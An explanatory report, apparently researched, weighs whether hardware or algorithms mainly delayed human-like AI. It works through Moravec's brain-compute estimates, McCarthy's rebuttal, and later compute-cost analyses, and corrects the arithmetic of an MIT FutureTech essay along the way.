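# Was hardware the main reason human-like AI was not built earlier?

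## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence. The name dates from the mid-1950s. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues set out to find how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. The mathematician Alan Turing had already predicted, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), that in about fifty years a computer would hold a typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling it from a person after five minutes.

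No such machine existed by 2000. Computers that could converse on almost any subject arrived only in the 2020s, about seventy years after the Dartmouth proposal.

People have blamed the delay on weak computers, missing ideas, engineers' choice of the wrong kind of computer, and a lack of reasons to pay for the work. The roboticist Hans Moravec is the best-known advocate of the first explanation. John McCarthy blamed missing ideas, and his 1955 proposal already named programming as the major obstacle. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an essay from the MIT FutureTech research group, gives a similar list of advantages that today's developers have over their predecessors: better algorithms, more data, more efficient hardware and more money.

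"Human-like AI" here means a system that can converse, reason across many subjects and do skilled work such as programming. This definition covers only what a system does, not whether it is conscious or learns as a child does. Researchers still dispute whether today's systems are human-level. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), reports that they passed that mark years ago by some older definitions and still lack essential faculties by others. This dispute matters less for the history, because nobody in 1990 had anything like the systems of the 2020s, whatever we call them. Under a stricter definition that required a robot as good with its hands as a child, human-like AI would still not have been built.

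### Networks, training and algorithms

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. Its output goes to units in the next layer. In a language model, the input numbers represent text, and the output numbers are scores for each possible next word. A network's abilities depend on its weights, and a large network has billions of them.

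Training is the process of setting a network's weights from data. Inference is running the finished network, for example to answer a question.

A toy network with one weight, set at 0.5, multiplies an input of 2 by that weight and outputs 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to the weight as −8, so raising the weight lowers the error. A small step against the slope (0.05 times 8) raises the weight to 0.9, which brings the output to 1.8 and the squared error down to 1.44. Training repeats such steps an enormous number of times.

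In a network with many layers, it is hard to find the slope for a weight deep inside, because that weight affects the error through every layer after it. The standard method is backpropagation, which came into general use in the mid-1980s. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, multiplying slopes layer by layer, to get the slope for every weight in a single sweep. The sweep takes roughly twice as much calculation as running the network forwards once. A cruder method would nudge one weight, rerun the network, note the change in the error, and repeat this for every other weight. For a network of a million weights, that takes a million reruns, while backpropagation takes about as much calculation as three. Switching to backpropagation therefore gives the same speedup as a computer some 300,000 times faster, which is why it is hard to separate the effect of better hardware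 from that of better ideas.

This report uses "algorithm" to mean the whole method by which a system learns and works. That includes its architecture (how the units connect), its learning rule, and its training recipe (choices such as the step size and the initial weights). Backpropagation is one part of an algorithm in this sense. Data and hardware are separate inputs.

### Measuring calculation

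Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored as digits plus an exponent, like 6.02 × 10²³. The EU AI Act's definition, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also counts assigning a value to such a number. FLOP/s means FLOP per second and measures speed. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

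Older writing on AI often measures computer speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any elementary step, such as fetching a number from memory or comparing two numbers. A machine without floating-point circuits may need dozens of instructions for one floating-point multiplication, so no fixed rate converts MIPS into FLOP/s. Comparing a MIPS figure with a FLOP/s figure is good enough to show a thousandfold difference in speed, but misleading for a threefold one.

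Training a model takes far more computation than using it once. Engineers estimate, as a rule of thumb, that a language model needs about two FLOP per weight for every word it produces and about six per weight for every word in its training text. A model with a billion weights, small by the standards of 2026, therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to learn from 20 billion words and about 10¹² to write a 500-word answer. Training it takes more than a hundred million times as much computation as writing the answer, so a computer fast enough to run the model can be far too slow to train it.

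The table gives rough speeds. Its last column shows how long each machine would take to perform 10²⁶ FLOP if it ran alone and without pause at its rated speed. MIT FutureTech assumes this figure, which is round and probably high, for training Anthropic's model Claude Opus.

| Machine | FLOP/s | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 | 6 million billion years |
| Research computer, early 1960s (IBM 7090 class) | about 10⁵ | 30,000 billion years |
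| Supercomputer, 1990 (Cray Y-MP class) | about 3 × 10⁹ | 1 billion years |
| Supercomputer, 2005 (IBM Blue Gene/L) | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10,000 years |
| Supercomputer, 2012 (Titan) | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 120 years |
| One accelerator chip on the rental market in 2026 (Nvidia H100) | about 10¹⁵ | 3,000 years |

The speeds of ENIAC, Titan and the H100 come from MIT FutureTech; the others are round figures for well-known machines of their day. An accelerator is a chip that does very many multiplications and additions at once. The H100 is not the newest accelerator, and developers train large models on tens of thousands of such chips together, which cuts the 3,000 years to weeks or months.

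The supercomputer ratings in the table are for arithmetic on long, precise numbers, while the H100's rating is for arithmetic on the shorter numbers that suffice for neural networks, so a 2026 chip does not beat the 2005 supercomputer at everything. No machine runs at its full rated speed on real work. MIT FutureTech assumes that Titan reaches 25 per cent of its rated speed and the H100 reaches 40 per cent.

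Speed also doesn't account for price, which has changed at least as much. ENIAC cost about $7 million in 2024 dollars. An H100, which is roughly two trillion times faster, rents for about $1.50 an hour.

Apart from the accelerator, the machines after ENIAC in the table are general-purpose computers, able to run any program that fits in their memory. Turing argued that since one digital computer can imitate any other machine that works in discrete steps, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new process, "considerations of speed apart". This bears on the complaint about the wrong kind of computer. A special machine for neural networks could be faster or cheaper, or use less electricity, but it would not compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute given enough time and memory. The last column of the table suggests, however, that the differences in speed are large.

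### Three meanings of "main reason"

People who call hardware the main reason for the delay may mean that human-like AI was impossible without better hardware (a necessary condition). They may mean that more hardware, with everything else unchanged, would have brought it forward more than any other change (the binding constraint). Or they may mean that hardware accounts for most of the measured improvement (the largest share). An invented example shows how much these three meanings can differ.

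Suppose that the power of an AI system is P = H × A, where H is the compute a leading laboratory can afford and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. The factor by which A grows is the compute-equivalent gain. A method with twice the A reaches the same performance on half the compute. Suppose also that H and A both equal 1 in 1960, that H grows tenfold every 15 years and A tenfold every 30, and that human-like AI arrives when P reaches a million. It would then arrive in 2020, when H is 10,000 and A is 100.

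Hardware was necessary, because the algorithms of 2020 on the hardware of 1960 give a P of only 100. The algorithms were also necessary, because those of 1960 on the hardware of 2020 give a P of 10,000, a hundredth of what is needed. Any factor that multiplies the others is necessary in this sense, including the electricity supply, so this test is not enough to identify the main reason.

P rose by six factors of ten. Hardware contributed four of these and algorithms two, so hardware's share is two thirds.

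In 1990, H is 100, A is 10, and P is 1,000 and rising tenfold each decade. Suppose a sponsor's money could either triple the hardware or pay for research that makes the algorithms ten times better, and that both inputs then keep growing at their old rates. Tripling the hardware would bring human-like AI forward by about five years, while improving the algorithms would bring it forward by ten. The algorithms were therefore the binding constraint, even though hardware's share of the improvement is twice theirs. If the same money had bought a hundred times as much hardware, hardware would have been the binding constraint.

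Economists who study poor countries use "binding constraint" in much the same way. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed that reformers look for the constraint whose removal would increase growth the most, rather than work through a standard list of reforms. Anyone who claims that one input was the binding constraint also needs to say how much each input could feasibly have been increased, which people debating AI often leave out.

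A deeper problem with shares is that when causes interact, part of the result can't be assigned to either one alone. The geneticist Richard Lewontin described this problem for heredity and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men each lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show how much of the wall each man built. In the invented example, hardware alone would have raised P by 9,999 and algorithms alone by 99. Together they raised it by 999,999, and about 99 per cent of that increase belongs to neither of them separately. Counting in factors of ten avoids this problem, because when inputs multiply, their factors of ten add up.

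That repair does not answer Lewontin's other objection, that a share depends on how much each cause varied in the cases studied. If hardware had not changed from 2000 to 2010, its measured share for that decade would be zero, even though P would still have depended on it as much as ever. A measured share reflects which input changed during a given period, and we cannot infer from it alone what would have happened if history had been different.

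The multiplication seems right as a first approximation. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by the forecasting group AI Impacts, makes a similar argument that hardware better than the brain's could make up for worse software, and the reverse. But some algorithmic improvements help little on a small computer and a great deal on a large one (a scale-dependent gain). A is then no longer a separate number, and the factors of ten can no longer be added. The right algorithm also doesn't help a computer whose memory cannot hold the network.

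### The swap test

This report uses a thought experiment, the swap test, to make the rival claims easier to compare. In the test, researchers in an earlier year receive either today's hardware or today's knowledge of algorithms. Whichever would have led to human-like AI sooner is the one they lacked more.

In the invented example, sending either the hardware or the algorithms of 2020 back to 1990 would not make human-like AI arrive any earlier. The 2020 hardware would raise P from 1,000 to 100,000, still too low by a factor of ten, and algorithms improving at their old pace would not close that gap until 2020. The 2020 algorithms would raise P only to 10,000, too low by a factor of a hundred, and hardware improving at its old pace would also take until 2020 to close the gap. Human-like AI in this example needs both the hardware and the algorithms of 2020, and getting one early does not speed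 up the other.

Any gain must come from how the recipients use the parcel. In the hardware swap, researchers could run in an afternoon an experiment that used to take years, and might find the missing methods faster. If their pace tripled, human-like AI would arrive in 2000. The size of this gain depends on how much discovery relies on experiment. In the knowledge swap, researchers with the algorithms would know what a big computer was good for, and could ask a government or a company to buy a hundred machines instead of one. Their gain depends largely on how much money people would have spent once they knew the method worked.

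The contents of the parcels also need limits. Chips are a fixed stock that the recipients cannot copy, whereas one set of papers can serve every laboratory in the world. Papers that report success also remove the doubt that kept investors away, a benefit separate from the method they describe. A chip plainly designed to multiply large tables of numbers is itself a hint about algorithms. For a fair comparison, the knowledge parcel should contain no instructions for making modern chips and no trained weights, since weights are the result of computation already done. Neither parcel should include the internet's store of text.

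The choice of year may matter most. The model with a billion weights described above needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Training it would take about 38 million years on the research computer of the early 1960s, and no budget of the time could have made that feasible. It would take nearly 1,300 years on the supercomputer of 1990. The supercomputer of 2005 would need under five days at its rated speed, or less than three weeks at a quarter of that speed.

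## The view that computing power was the limit

Training even a small modern language model would have taken more than a thousand years on the best computer of 1990, which is the simplest reason to think hardware caused the delay. Hans Moravec reached much the same conclusion in the 1970s by comparing computers with the brain.

### Moravec's estimates from vision

In the early 1970s Moravec was writing programs that estimated distance from pairs of pictures. His laboratory's PDP-10, a mainframe that ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), was far too slow to run them in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but that the necessary theory was missing. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) tried to measure how far short the machines fell.

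Moravec treated what we see as a picture of a million points, because about a million nerve fibres leave each eye. From the thickness of the visual cortex, he guessed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations to each point, such as subtracting the average brightness of its surroundings. He assumed ten pictures a second, which gives 10¹⁰ operations per second. The PDP-10 could do about 6,250, so the visual system was 1.6 million times faster. Moravec cut this factor to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

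He assumed that the whole brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second. Using a comparable measure of how fast a machine can change its state, he estimated that the brain was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s.

Moravec compared AI to flight. Early aircraft designers struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight, and they learned to refine wings only after they had flown crude aeroplanes. With enough power, he wrote, "a shingle will fly". He thought researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most problems in AI and were spending their careers looking for ones that needed less computing power, which might not exist.

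He also expected the gap to close quickly. He forecast that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s, or one for a dollar. By his later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so even four years later than he predicted, the price was about a thousand times his forecast.

His best-known estimate is in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* It starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its wiring and engineers had written programs that did similar work. The retina reports about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one of them. Matching the retina therefore takes

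10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the brain. He describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume below 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is therefore at least 30,000 times larger, so his figure of 100,000 is possible but generous. The same paper puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, and scaling by that ratio of only 1,000 would lower the total to 10¹² operations per second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recalls that his estimate rose from 10¹² in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling by volume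 instead of by number of neurons, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue at chess would take about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if it were one three-hundredth, the same reasoning would support an estimate ten times higher. The second check used memory. The brain has a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, which at one byte each make 100 million megabytes. Computers have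 usually had about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so this also gives 100 million MIPS. This is slightly better evidence, though the byte per synapse is also a guess.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec also argued from history that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the computer power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Researchers were getting cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put the price of the computers they used at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Defence money shrank, more groups shared what was left, and some researchers still believed that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

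After 1990 computer prices could not fall much further, and the speed available to AI programs began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years machines became able to read varied type, take dictation and follow roads. According to Moravec, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 to follow a complicated grey patch, and 100 to follow a road. If the field had really had only one decade of growing computer power by 1998, its poor record before then was weak evidence about whether its ideas were any good.

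Chess is the best support for this view, because companies always lent chess programmers their fastest machines. Over forty years, chess programs improved fairly steadily from hopeless play to beating the world champion, while the number of positions they could explore grew by a factor of ten million. Moravec conceded that they also needed "a handful of good ideas".

Outside chess the evidence is harder to interpret, because methods changed as computers got faster. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University that Moravec cites, ran in 1992 on a workstation with about 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It also learned its statistical tables from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Moravec argued that hand-written programs do best at 1 MIPS and learning programs at 100. He may well be right, but we cannot tell from his examples how much faster hardware and new methods each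 contributed.

A lack of money also partly explains the long stall. According to Moravec, the supercomputers of 1990 did a billion calculations a second, a thousand times more than the typical AI machine, but AI researchers seldom got to use them. Even those supercomputers were 100,000 times slower than the brain, he estimated. If that estimate is right, better funding would have produced better AI in 1990, but nothing close to a human mind.

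Moravec's flat line is probably a fair picture of the computing power used in the typical laboratory, but it does not describe the most ambitious learning experiments. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the total calculation that went into training 123 notable systems. Before 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, which over Moravec's thirty years would be growth of roughly 100,000-fold. Moravec described the computer that an ordinary AI project used, and most such projects trained nothing, whereas Sevilla and colleagues picked out milestones in machine learning and counted the whole training run, however long it lasted. Only 19 of their milestones were from before 2010.

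### Later estimates of the brain

Researchers have since made many more estimates of the brain's computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, a range of 16 orders of magnitude.

Much of that range comes from researchers asking different questions. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to emulate a brain by copying its workings. They estimated that a network of spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model that included the neurons' detailed electrical behaviour 10²², and one that included their chemistry 10²⁵. Eric Drexler asked only what it would take to match the brain's performance. He compared particular AI tasks with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more than enough. Emulation might require copying every molecule, which a machine may not need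 in order to hold a conversation.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
- scaling up from one part of the brain, as Moravec did
- using the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit
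- inferring computation from the traffic of signals inside the brain

Carlsmith found figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is within the plausible range, but Carlsmith gave little weight to evidence from the retina. Nobody knows how much calculation would reproduce everything a retina does, and some recent neural-network models of its cells suggest higher numbers. The rest of the brain may also work differently from the retina.

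The table lists each estimate with the approximate year in which the world's fastest supercomputer reached that speed. It counts one instruction as one FLOP, which is accurate enough at this scale.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Fastest supercomputer reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | 1997 |
| Moravec, 1980s | 10¹³ | 2001 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2005 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
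| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 2001 to 2018 |
| AI Impacts, from communication speed | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2011 to 2020 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2022 |

None of these figures is a minimum. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so his methods can suggest that a given speed is enough, but not that a slower computer would fail. The argument that hardware held AI back depends on showing that slower computers would have failed. A brain estimate of 10¹⁵ does not rule out that a clever program could do the same tasks on a much slower machine.

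If hardware speed were all that mattered, the smaller estimates of the brain's computing power would have put the arrival of human-like AI much too early. Moravec noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech wired together 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and got more than 10¹³ operations per second, his 1980s estimate for a whole brain. In 2017, AI Impacts gave a 30 per cent chance that hardware as fast as a brain was already available for the price of a human worker, and took the absence of human-level AI as some evidence against hardware being so important.

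AI Impacts compared the cost of hardware that matches a brain with the cost of a person. It assumed that a person costs about $100 an hour and that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a range it got by comparing how fast brains and computers pass information around. In 2026, matching a brain takes 10 to 340 H100 chips at their rated speed, which rent for $15 to $510 an hour. So the hardware costs less than a person at the low end of the range but not yet at the high end, even though systems that converse and write programs have been in wide use for several years.

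A good reply to the objection about dates is that a computer fast enough to run a mind is not fast enough to train one. Moravec himself expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machines inside the robots, and then to copy the result. A thousand times his brain estimate is 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations, and that training Google's PaLM, from 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴. A supercomputer of that speed would have needed about five weeks to train GPT-3 and most of a year to train PaLM.

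The fastest supercomputers reached 10¹⁷ operations per second only around 2018, so Moravec's numbers give about the right period once training is included. But they depend on several guesses, any of which could have been off by a factor of ten or more, so they support the hardware view only mildly.

### Old ideas and cheaper machines

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI methods rather than from comparisons with the brain. He held that the methods that win in the end are general ones that can use more and more computation, and he named two, search and learning. Researchers keep building in their own knowledge of a subject because it helps right away, he argued, but computation then becomes so much cheaper that a simpler method outperforms theirs.

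Sutton gave four cases. Chess programs won by searching deeply, to the dismay of people who had tried to teach them how experts think, and programs for the board game Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on facts about words and the vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s. Computer vision moved from hand-designed features, such as edges, to networks that learn their own features.

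Go is the hardest case to explain by hardware alone. Sutton himself says that success at Go also depended on learning to judge positions through self-play, which Deep Blue had hardly used. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train the version of AlphaGo published in January 2016. Titan, a supercomputer from 2012, could have done that much calculation in a little over three days at a quarter of its rated speed. So for at least the last few years before AlphaGo, fast enough machines existed, but either the method or somebody willing to pay for the attempt was missing.

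Sutton was advising researchers on which methods to pursue, and this does not refute that advice. Search and learning are algorithms, and he wrote that speech recognition advanced when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". His four cases are all successes, so an assessment of the general claim would also have to include methods that used a great deal of computation and failed.

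Schmidhuber (2022) makes a more direct claim in a section of *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* called "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" He argues that the recent successes of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, came from algorithms of the last century and would have been impossible without faster computers. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, and by 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. In 1967 Shun-Ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together in small steps down the slope of the error, and he and his student Saito trained a five-layer network in which two layers could learn. Seppo Linnainmaa published backpropagation in 1970. At that time, computing cost billions of times more than it does now.

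Schmidhuber estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of ten every five years since 1941, when Konrad Zuse's Z3 performed about one operation per second. By 2021, the same amount of money, adjusted for inflation, bought about 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Schmidhuber's dates show that some central ideas are much older than their success, which is hard to explain if only ideas were missing. But this does not mean the ideas of 1970 were complete, since a network with two trainable layers is far simpler than a language model, and his own history lists decades of further inventions. Several of those came from his group, and he acknowledges that this may look like a conflict of interest. "Impossible without faster computers" also means only that hardware was necessary, and the algorithms were necessary too.

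Researchers at the time noticed that computing power limited their work. In a 1990 review of thirty years of neural network research, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that the speed of ordinary computers kept simulated networks small.

### The price of a modern training run in 1946 and 2012

In May 2026 Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson of MIT FutureTech estimated what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, their assumption for Claude Opus, would have cost on the hardware of earlier years. If the true number of FLOP is lower, all the estimated costs fall by the same factor and the comparison between years stays the same. They concluded that hardware efficiency, meaning how much calculation a dollar buys, had been the binding constraint on AI for seventy years.

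The calculation divides a machine's lifetime cost by its lifetime FLOP, then multiplies by 10²⁶. ENIAC, the US Army's 1946 computer, cost $487,000 to build. It drew 150 kilowatts, so at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, nine years of electricity would have cost about $237,000, bringing the total to $724,000. Running continuously at 500 FLOP/s, it would have performed 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP in that time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need 700 trillion ENIACs working for nine years. Their total cost, multiplied by 16.93 to adjust for inflation, is $8.6 × 10²¹ in 2026 dollars, or about 70 million times the world's current annual output.

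The same calculation for the other two machines uses MIT FutureTech's assumptions that Titan ran for seven years at 25 per cent of its rated speed and that an H100 runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed.

| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | H100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in money of the time | $724,000 over nine years | $127 million over seven years | $1.50 an hour |
| FLOP performed in that period | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
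| Machines needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | 700 trillion | 67 | 70 million chip-hours |
| Total in 2026 dollars | $8.6 × 10²¹ | $12 billion | $105 million |

These totals match the essay's, but the essay makes errors in comparing them. The price fell by a factor of about 719 billion from 1946 to 2012, whereas the essay gives 719 trillion. From 2012 to 2026 it fell by a factor of 114. The earlier fall was therefore about 6 billion times larger than the later one, whereas the essay gives 6 trillion.

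The comparison between better hardware and greater investment has a more serious problem. Brown and Fogelson assumed that investment grew 1.5-fold a year until 2012 and has grown 4.3-fold a year since, but those are almost exactly the growth rates of training compute. Sevilla and colleagues' doubling time of 21 months is equivalent to 1.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Training compute grows both when developers spend more and when each dollar buys more, so the growth in spending is the growth in compute divided by the gain in hardware efficiency.

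| | 1946 to 2012 | 2012 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute, from the essay's yearly rates | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 7.4 × 10⁸ |
| Gain in calculation per dollar | 7.2 × 10¹¹ | 114 |
| Implied growth in spending per training run | 0.6 | 6.5 million |

By these figures, spending per run stayed roughly flat for 66 years, and cheaper hardware accounts for all the growth in compute. According to the essay, hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment before 2012, but that calculation is off by a factor of 1,000. The corrected ratio is 1.7, and even that means little because the "investment" figure already includes the effect of cheaper hardware.

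The essay reports that after 2012 investment grew 6 million times more than hardware efficiency. Because its "investment" is actually compute, that ratio is the growth in spending. Figures for actual systems show an increase of similar size. Epoch AI puts AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $56 in 2026 money at Titan's price per FLOP. An increase from $56 to $105 million is nearly two million-fold. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending, and according to its *Data on AI Models*, the main driver since 2018 has probably been the use of more chips.

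It is much less certain that spending per training run was flat before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 17 to 29 months for the doubling time of training compute. Over 66 years, that range allows anything from a 5,000-fold fall in spending per run to a 150-fold rise. Moravec's account of ever cheaper machines makes a large rise unlikely.

Hardware has kept improving at nearly its old pace, so the essay's description of the last decade as a time of minimal gains in efficiency also needs changing. Calculation per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over the 66 years from 1946 to 2012 and 1.4-fold a year over the 14 years from 2012 to 2026. Schmidhuber's rule of thumb gives 1.6-fold. The change after 2012 was that companies began to spend on hardware, although part of the recent gain in calculation per dollar comes from using shorter numbers.

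The central conclusion about 1946 holds even if the estimate is a million times too high, because the run would still cost seventy times the world's output today. Cheap hardware also made the later spending worthwhile. Training compute grew by about 20.5 factors of ten between 1946 and 2026, and cheaper hardware supplied 14 of them, or about two thirds. That is hardware's share of the growth in compute, not of the progress in AI, which also came from better algorithms and data.

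Hardware efficiency was no longer the binding constraint by the end of the seventy-year period. By 2012 the full run would have cost $12 billion, which Brown and Fogelson themselves consider within reach of a government or a very large company. A run the size of GPT-3's would have cost about $37 million and taken Titan a year and a half, but nobody tried anything similar. From about then, knowing what to train, or being willing to pay for it, would have brought human-like AI forward more than better chips would have.

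The main weakness of the estimate is that it covers only one known method. Brown and Fogelson took the compute that developers use now and asked what it would have cost earlier. That does not rule out a method that needs less compute, either one that nobody has found or one that researchers might have found if they had been looking for it on slow machines. The human brain is some evidence that less than the assumed 10²⁶ FLOP could be enough. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years, a hundredth of the assumed amount, and his plausible range gives anything from 10²² to 10²⁶. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so this comparison understates the compute needed, but nobody knows by how much.

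We can at least work out how much less compute the unknown method would have had to use. Suppose a sponsor was ready to spend $10 billion in today's money, and computing prices fell smoothly between ENIAC and Titan. In 2005, the method would have had to be about 20 times more efficient than the one used today. The figure rises to about 10,000 times in 1990, 40 million times in 1970, and nearly a trillion times in 1946. In the first decades of AI, it seems that no plausible idea could have made up for the lack of computing power. This is much less clear for 1990, because a brain at the bottom of Carlsmith's range would learn with about 10,000 times less computation than the run that Brown and Fogelson priced.

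## The view that ideas were the limit

Moravec's argument leaves open whether a better program could have done the same work on a much slower computer. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought it could. Moravec dated his essay 12 May 1976, and the file containing McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), dates from 29 May.

### McCarthy's reply to Moravec

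McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the computing power. He thought "present computers well enough programmed" could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power that Moravec wanted.

These opinions are consistent if finding the right program takes more computing power than running it. McCarthy denied that computing power would be enough to produce human-like AI, or that a finished one would need much of it. He did not deny that faster machines would have led to human-like AI sooner.

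His remark about a billion times more power has held up well. A billion times the speed of a PDP-10 is about 10¹⁵ instructions a second, roughly the rated speed of one H100. Anyone can now rent one, but most AI programs of 1976 would gain little from it. One example is MYCIN, a program from 1974 that diagnosed blood infections. According to *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), it did better than medical students and practising doctors as long as its users observed its limits. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, doctors, death or events in time, and a faster computer would not have supplied them.

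McCarthy also used Moravec's own figures against him. Moravec estimated that a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one of vision's thousand or so operations to a picture. Analysing one picture would therefore take 160,000 seconds, just under two days, or about nine hours on the KL-10, a newer model. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If researchers knew a brute-force solution to vision, as he claimed, he could have left it running overnight and shown the result. McCarthy said it was "simply false" that they knew such solutions to most AI problems.

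This is a good argument, because a demonstration, unlike a robot, doesn't have to see in real time. Still, nobody gets a vision program right on the first attempt, and when each run takes two days, a researcher gets fewer than 200 attempts a year. The arithmetic also leaves out learning. Training AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, would have taken a PDP-10 about 15,000 years.

### Later claims about modest hardware

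McCarthy held his view for decades. In the same 2007 article, a set of questions and answers begun in 1996, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would succeed. Moravec recalled in 2004 that this had been the orthodox view in the 1970s, and that McCarthy used to joke that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

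Other writers have since made similar claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, estimated a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run a mind as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that people would already have known the method for about three years.

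Byrnes also quotes a conversation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, went much further. Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level mind onto a 286, a chip from 1982, but added "or maybe not, I don't know". He also said he wouldn't be surprised if humans eventually got AGI onto a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand.

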